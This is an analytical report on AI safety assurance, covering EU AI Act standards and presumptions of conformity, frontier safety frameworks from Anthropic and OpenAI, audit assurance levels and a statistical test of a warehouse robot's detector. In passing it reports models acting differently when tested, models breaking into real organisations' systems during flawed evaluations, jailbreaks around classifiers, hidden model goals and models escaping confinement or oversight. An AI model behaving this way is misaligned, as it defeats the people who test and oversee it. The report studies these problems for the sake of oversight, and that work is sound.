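These percentages don't show how common the gap is among real companies, because the same researchers invented the company, chose the measure and scored the evidence. Meridian's seven major nonconformities would also have kept it from getting a certificate until it corrected them. The case is more useful as a counterexample of the kind used against process standards in general, because it describes a possible company that meets an obligation on paper but hardly monitors the practice behind it.

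A high score would not establish that the robots are safe either, because CEDAR-42001 still works from management records. Its creators state that reaching the target level does not show that the underlying system is safe or secure. If it flags weak monitoring of perception, someone still has to test the detector.

### The Cruise crash

Surve and colleagues applied their 159 questions to the public record of the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. They could answer only 51, and found 50 nonconformities and one conformity. The imbalance is unsurprising, because investigators write about what went wrong and rarely describe routine work that went well.

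Two of the findings show what the second stage adds. An ordinary audit would list both the company's communication about the crash and the vehicle's decision to pull over after the collision as major nonconformities. CEDAR-42001 assigns the first to governance, where the remedy involves disclosure and review, and the second to decision-making and control, where engineers have to make the vehicle stay still when it can't locate a pedestrian. Other findings concerned perception and human supervision, where remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended.

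The exercise supports management standards in one respect, because a braking test would not have uncovered poor communication with regulators. But it does not show that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have prevented the crash. The assessors knew the outcome, and they used the same public reports to score the company and to interpret the scores. Cruise also could not have held a certificate at the time, since ISO did not publish the standard until that December. An auditor visiting in September, before the crash, would have had to think of asking what the vehicle does after it hits someone, without any clause of ISO/IEC 42001 to prompt the question.

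### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Only a harmonised standard does, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested and then accepted. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and its *General FAQ* adds some details. The steps are these:

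1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A committee drafts the standard. For AI this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. EU officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The standards body publishes the finished text, and the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the legal provisions.
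4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.
5. From then on, under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that whoever conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that it covers.

The third step compares one text with another and does not test whether products made under the standard hurt fewer people. Outsiders have also found the drafting process hard to follow. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

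The first AI standard to complete all five steps was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date on which it took legal effect. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. (The Act calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.)

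In July, BSI announced that the standard provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard, and too broad, because the presumption it later gave covers only one article of the Act. BSI's certification staff were more careful in *EN 18286*, a webinar on 21 July, in which Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) told companies that the standard was not yet in the *Official Journal*.

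Annex ZA of a harmonised standard matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. The law firm CMS expects auditors and authorities to use this annex to test whether a company's files cover its legal duties. If the annex omits an article, conformity to the standard gives no presumption of conformity with that article, however extensively the clauses cover the subject.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to make the whole case for compliance itself. If suitable standards are missing or incomplete, the Commission can issue common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. CMS notes that providers must follow these specifications unless they can show that their alternative protects people at least as well.

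### Organisation and product in one standard

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap heavily in their clauses on leadership, planning, staff and review. But Article 17 also requires the provider to have procedures for designing and testing its AI systems, managing their data, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents. It is part of a product law, and Naderi and colleagues conclude that a purely organisational standard could not cover it. They found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the duties to report serious incidents and to communicate with the authorities.

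The drafters therefore combined two kinds of duty. In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies received for comment, Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 deal mostly with the organisation, while Clauses 8 and 9 follow each AI system from design to use. The draft has separate clauses for the risk that the management system doesn't work (Clause 6.1) and for risks from the product (Clause 8.1, in the part on making the product).

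EN 18286 also changes the meaning of "quality". In the general ISO vocabulary, a product has quality to the degree that it fulfils the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, quality means fulfilling the regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. The vehicle's quality therefore includes the safety of the woman in the warehouse aisle, even though she did not buy it.

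Companies outside the law's high-risk category can also use the standard, but most of the legal requirements it refers to do not apply to their systems. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the final draft clause by clause and judged that an auditor could assess about 47% of it for such a company as written and another 37% after some reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% has no content without the high-risk duties. They warn that unless the company declares which requirements it is working to, "quality" under this definition means almost nothing.

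For a high-risk provider, an EN 18286 audit should examine the product more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the provider must keep evidence for each system. But even EN 18286's product clauses mostly set requirements for what the provider does, such as verifying and validating the camera detector, keeping the results and monitoring the detector after sale. An assessor may see the test result in the file, but conformity alone does not guarantee that the result was better than 1 miss in 10,000. The French maker of PIP breast implants passed audits of its quality system while it was filling implants with industrial silicone. Naderi and colleagues state that EN 18286 is not a "product conformity assessment procedure".

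### The standards still to come

Five other drafts from the same committee cover the requirements on the AI system itself. Naderi and colleagues list them by number and subject, and the third column gives the requirements in the matching article of the Act.

| Draft | Subject | What the Act demands |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Find the foreseeable risks, reduce them until what remains is acceptable, and test against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) |
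| prEN 18284 | Data governance | Use data that are relevant, representative and suited to the setting (Article 10) |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Record events, inform users and let people intervene (Articles 12 to 14) |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level of both (Article 15) |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Resist attempts to alter the system's use or output, including attacks on its training data (Article 15) |

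For Property B, the draft on accuracy and robustness matters most. The Act sets no miss rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. A cross-sector standard can specify how providers should choose and measure accuracy, but the Act covers both recruitment software and safety components of lifts, so a single figure for every system would make little sense. The risk management draft might protect the warehouse worker more, because a provider that has to fix its thresholds before testing can't lower them after a bad result.

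The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late, according to its recitals. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. These dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are not ready. On 2 December 2026, Arthur Cox still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. A company that follows it today is presumed to meet a duty that does not yet apply to it.

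A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties for that system unless it later changes the design significantly. A warehouse in 2029 could therefore have two vehicles with the same detector, only one of which has to meet the Act's requirements.

### Who checks

Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate, because under Article 43 the providers of most systems in Annex III assess their own systems and issue a declaration. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. According to one of the BSI slides, all providers and deployers of high-risk systems must undergo third-party assessment, which overstates the law.

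For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law. Naderi and colleagues list three parts to the notified body's work in this procedure: assessing the quality management system, reviewing the technical documentation, and verifying the models and datasets. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must run adequate tests itself. A certificate based on such tests is better evidence about the detector than one based on the management audit, so a buyer should ask which of the three parts the assessor relied on.

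Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, manufacturers cannot take a product out of the high-risk category by applying harmonised standards and assessing the product themselves, as some had hoped to do. Following a standard can change how a provider shows compliance, but it does not change how hazardous the product is.

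### Article 42 as a worked case

Article 42 contains three further routes to a presumption of conformity, each narrowly worded. The text below follows the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, which includes the July amendments. Suppose the Act's high-risk duties apply to the warehouse vehicle's camera detector.

Under the first paragraph, authorities presume that the detector meets Article 10(4), which requires datasets to take account of the specific setting in which the vehicle will work, if the company trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. The inference is close to circular, since data that reflect the night shift also take account of it. The presumption also covers only the data, and a team with the right images can still train a bad detector.

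Under the second paragraph, a system with a cybersecurity certificate from an EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers them. The first such scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, so its certificates cover only the claims in a product's security target. If the target covers logins and software updates but not printed patterns that fool a camera, the certificate creates no presumption that the system resists such patterns.

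The Digital Omnibus added the third paragraph, which covers systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Systems that meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. "Deemed" is stronger than "presumed", and the paragraph lacks the qualifier "in so far as". But one of the conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires, so the provider still has to show that the system reaches that level.

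| What the provider can show | What the law then presumes | What remains open about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A quality management system that conforms to EN 18286 | Compliance with Article 17 | Whether the provider's test results were good enough |
| Training and test data that reflect the warehouse | Compliance with Article 10(4) | Whether the detector learned to recognise people from those data |
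| A cybersecurity certificate under an EU scheme | Compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it | Attacks outside the certificate, and misses that involve no attacker |
| The conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act | Compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 | Misses that involve no attacker |

A provider could have all four and a detector that fails Property B.

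### A presumption is not a finding of fact

A legal presumption only determines who has to produce evidence first. A company whose quality system conformed to EN 18286 gained a presumption of conformity on 14 October 2026, but its detector missed the same share of people as it had the day before.

An authority can overcome the presumption in two ways. It can show that the provider does not conform to the standard, for example because the monitoring described in its manual never took place. Or it can show that the provider breaches the law despite conforming. The Act allows for this second case. When a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, the possible reasons listed in Article 79 include shortcomings in a harmonised standard. A member state can also formally object to the standard itself, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict its reference in the *Official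 Journal*.

Evidence to rebut a presumption has to concern the duty that the authority presumes the company has met. Suppose an inspector tests the vehicle at night and the detector misses one person in fifty. This does not directly rebut the presumption about quality management, because a company with a sound quality system can still make a bad detector. To rebut the presumption about data, she would have to show that the images do not reflect the night shift. But if no harmonised standard on accuracy is in force, she may not need to rebut anything, because the company has no presumption on accuracy and must justify its miss rate itself.

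Under Article 82 of the Act, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health or safety, the authority must require the provider to take action. Lawmakers would not have needed this article if they had thought that compliance guaranteed safety.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by outside experts, to help providers meet these duties until harmonised standards exist. Signing it is voluntary.

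The Code has a weaker legal effect than a cited standard. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. A provider that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

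Some of the Code's commitments, like much of ISO/IEC 42001, are about the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which applies to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about that management. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

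The wording was unclear enough that the report applies the usual methods of legal interpretation to it and ends with a checklist. An assessor could use the checklist to establish that a named person is responsible for the risk of, say, a model helping with a cyberattack, but not whether the model would help. To find that out, she would need the provider's evaluations of the model and its Safety and Security Framework, where the Code also requires the provider to describe who is responsible for what.

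## What frontier safety frameworks and their audits establish

Several developers of general-purpose models had written their own safety rules before the EU's Code of Practice called for a Safety and Security Framework. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and leave everyday errors to other policies.

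Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot could help a science graduate make a known pathogen. A typical framework would have the developer do the following:

1. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would be dangerous without protection.
2. Evaluate the model to see whether it reaches the threshold, for example by asking it questions about laboratory work.
3. If it does, add the required safeguard, such as a classifier, a program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones.
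4. Decide whether the safeguard is good enough to release the model or continue training it.

In a frontier safety framework, the developer commits to having safeguard Y in place if the model can do X. The public cares that nobody uses the model to cause a catastrophe. The commitment ensures this only if three assumptions are true: any model that could contribute to the catastrophe can do X, so the threshold is in the right place; the developer's tests reveal that ability whenever the model has it; and Y prevents the harm.

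### A commitment from Anthropic and one from OpenAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, limits on who can use the model without classifiers, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards (jailbreaks).

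If Anthropic keeps this commitment in full, its classifiers today are no weaker than its first ones. Someone could check that by running the same attacks against both. But the comparison wouldn't establish a maximum rate at which attacks succeed. If a classifier stops 99% of jailbreak attempts and an attacker tries 500 different ones, about five will get through. Attackers also improve, so a classifier that is as strong as it was a year ago may protect people less.

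Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is closer to a safety property. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but it commits only to the protections, writing that it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers adapt.

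OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in one of them must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development.

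If OpenAI keeps this commitment in full, the risk from a deployed model is by definition sufficiently small, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. One manager might accept a classifier that lets through 1 dangerous request in 100 and another might insist on 1 in 10,000, and both could report that they had followed the framework. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

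### Whether the threshold is in the right place

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to set a threshold. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

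In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors offset the gain, because the overall trend might then continue without accelerating. If the threshold had been worded differently, the same models in the same laboratory could have crossed it. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

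METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this point in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a report dated one day before that filing, Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the report covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's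 research is going. A customer who reads that Anthropic has crossed a threshold therefore can't infer what the model she uses can do.

### Whether the tests find the ability

A capability test shows what the testers got the model to do. Someone with better prompts, tools or more time may get it to do more. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. As a result, a reader of the policy no longer knows how much margin to expect.

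Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Evaluators can be wrong about the test environment too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations that had been set up incorrectly.

### Whether the safeguard works

One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A better search should help Anthropic fix more vulnerabilities, but the goal only compares two ways of searching, so reaching it does not establish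 how many vulnerabilities remain.

A safeguard also protects only where it is switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about eleven months. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report. Anyone who tested the classifiers on the public product during those months could have found them working and never learned that they were off for contractors.

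### The developer can rewrite the text

A company decides on changes to its own frontier safety framework, whereas ISO, not the company seeking a certificate, decides on changes to its standards. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of which took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's board must approve each change, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the differences.

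GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy's central promise, which was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version of 24 February removed that promise. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Anthropic still commits to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

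A smaller change can matter just as much to someone relying on a particular safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but meeting the standard established less after the change than before it.

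OpenAI revises its framework less often. In August 2026, it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company has good reason to revise a threshold once it has a real model to compare with it. But commercial pressure is also greatest then, and outsiders may not be able to tell which led to the change.

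### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

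They also calculated that a company would score 54% if, for each criterion, it copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, which includes safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

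The companies could improve governance a great deal by copying each other, since other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. For risk analysis, even the best of current practice reaches only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some necessary methods may not exist yet.

Under their standard for safeguards, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the safeguards work, and explains why the second keeps the risk within the tolerance. For example, a company might write that if novices using the model complete a laboratory task more than 20% of the time, its classifier must block at least 99.9% of related requests. It would then have to show why 99.9% is enough.

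No company scored as much as 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Without a defined tolerance, nobody can show that a company's safeguards reduce risk enough. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise notes that the frameworks lack quantitative risk thresholds and that their effectiveness is uncertain.

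Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance. Most described open research questions when addressing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Many important decisions were optional. For example, a company "may consider" a pause. Such wording is easy to comply with, so an auditor learns very little by finding that the company complied.

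The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text. Stelling and colleagues warn that they don't show how good the commitment is or what the company does in practice. A company with a vague framework could have excellent safeguards. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

### Four levels of assurance

Finding out what a company does in practice requires access to its internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts access to confidential information for this purpose. These auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

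Audits can differ enormously in how much the auditor sees, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and checks | What the auditor may conclude | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if that information is right | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some trust still needed | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
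| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, though significant deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no deception large enough to change the findings took place | No |

The auditor's access could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Higher levels require more of this access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the team read very sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them.

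To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that its classifier blocks 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the public chatbot herself and read the company's test report. She could then say the figure looks right for this product, assuming the report is honest. At AAL-2, she would also look at how employees and contractors use the model, and might find that they use it without the classifier. At AAL-3, she might take the usage records directly from the company's servers instead of accepting a copy. At AAL-4, she would need a way to rule out that engineers had altered the records or given her a safer model than the one customers use.

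Brundage and colleagues call the mistake at the first level an abstraction error, in which someone examines one component and treats the finding as if it covered the whole company. Anthropic's contractor exchanges are a good example of this error.

### Why they prefer levels to a pass

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, because audits differ in how much certainty they provide. A single pass mark would not show this difference. An auditor who spends a week with the company's documents and one who spends six months inside the company could both write "no serious problems found", but an insurer should not treat the two statements alike.

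Like the step from Level B to Level A in DO-178C, a higher AAL adds confidence in the findings but does not measure how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous. Companies may still advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety rating, so readers who see the label also need to know what the auditor found.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that assumes the classifier is on for all users would lapse on the day someone turns it off for contractors. This only works if a monitoring system detects the change, so they propose combining periodic deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after new releases or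 serious incidents.

### What METR could report about Anthropic

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can add and where they can fall short. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report, much other confidential data, and interviews with its researchers. METR used this access to publicly criticise Anthropic's view of its threshold, which nobody could have done as well from the published report.

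Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because that evidence is redacted, other researchers can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

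Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

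The claims under review are themselves judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues in eight main claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The sixth claim is that if a model had such aims everywhere and nobody knew, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two reviewers could both accept that phrase, one taking it to mean 60% and the other 90%. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than it believes. This list makes the report more useful than a bare statement of compliance because critics can see which assumptions to challenge.

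Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the public version of the Risk Report omits important information and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Whether a review is required therefore depends partly on Anthropic's own interpretation of a disputed threshold. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

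### What US law and the White House accord hold companies to

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the law provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises but largely lets them choose what to promise. It therefore also rewards vague wording, because a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to block 99.9% of certain requests.

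Developers also keep the text that the law covers separate from their main policy. Anthropic deals with legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. An ambitious promise in the main policy may not appear in the legal one, so readers have reason to check both.

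OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sometimes covers the risks that arise when a model used only inside the company gets around human oversight. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

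| Arrangement | What someone checks | Does the check concern a property of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether the developer published a framework and kept to it | Only if the framework makes a definite claim about the model |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | Not directly |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | No |
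| External review of Anthropic's Risk Report | Whether the reasoning and conclusions about risk are sound | Yes, but mainly through evidence that Anthropic supplies |

Under Anthropic's policy, a third party will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year. A clean result would show that Anthropic published its reports on time and briefed the right people, but not that the risk estimates in those reports were correct.

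A common standard could at least stop each company from setting its own test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. No member could then rewrite the requirements alone, but the companies that have to follow them would still help write them, a practice Knight criticised in older safety standards.

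### Safety cases before training

Most of these commitments take effect once a model exists. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level and make the argument harder to get right than in aviation or nuclear power.

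The guidelines address two weaknesses that critics find in safety cases: authors look for evidence that they are right, and nobody updates the document. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

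The case has to cover how the team trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run at once. This is similar to the expiring audit findings that Brundage and colleagues want, except that OpenAI itself decides whether an assumption has failed.

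OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public. It also reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system that confines them. "The model had no internet access during training" is a definite claim that an auditor with access to the network could check. Whether the model will stay within its instructions after release is much harder to check, and OpenAI relies on tests of its behaviour for that.

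## How much evidence each product must still supply

A developer who relies on behavioural tests needs to know how many are enough, which depends on what the requirements already establish. The table below applies eight typical requirements to the warehouse vehicle.

| Requirement | What conformity establishes | What it leaves open | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the training data | People reviewed the images | Whether the detector learned to recognise people from them | Tests on encounters that nobody used for training |
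| Log detections and stops | The vehicle keeps a record | Misses, because a camera that misses someone logs nothing | A second record of where people were |
| Keep below 2 m/s | The vehicle never goes faster | Whether it stops in time on this floor | Braking tests and floor checks |
| Reach a declared detection accuracy | The detector reached the figure on one test set | Whether it does as well in this warehouse | Thousands of independent encounters there |
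| Let a human supervisor intervene | A trained supervisor has a stop button | Whether she notices a problem in time | Timed trials with unannounced faults |
| Withstand small changes to the image | The answer stays the same for the changes tested | Whether the first answer was right, and what happens with new clothing or postures | Tests with correct labels and larger changes |
| Resist listed attacks | The listed attacks failed | Attacks that nobody listed | A long search by skilled attackers |
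| Monitor the vehicle after release | Someone runs a monitoring procedure | Whether it reveals misses before an injury | Staged misses, to see how many the procedure catches |

The speed limit requires the least further evidence, because the stopping-distance formula provides most of the remaining argument. Human oversight requires more than it seems to, because at top speed the vehicle travels 3 m in the 1.5 s a supervisor takes to react and press the button.

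Most of the evidence in the last column comes from this vehicle in this building, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can collect enough of it for a learned system. Property B is the claim that the camera detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people whom the scanner cannot see. We can work out how much evidence this claim needs with a short calculation.

### Solving Property B

Let p be the chance that the detector misses a hidden person in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it misses nobody in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. The company wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse. It therefore chooses n so that a detector with exactly that rate would get through without a miss only 5% of the time:

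(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 encounters without a miss therefore support Property B at 95% confidence. If the company allows one miss, it needs about 47,400 encounters, because that is where the chance of at most one miss, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), falls to 5%.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Days for one vehicle that meets 200 hidden people a day | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
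|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 237 | 31% | 92% |
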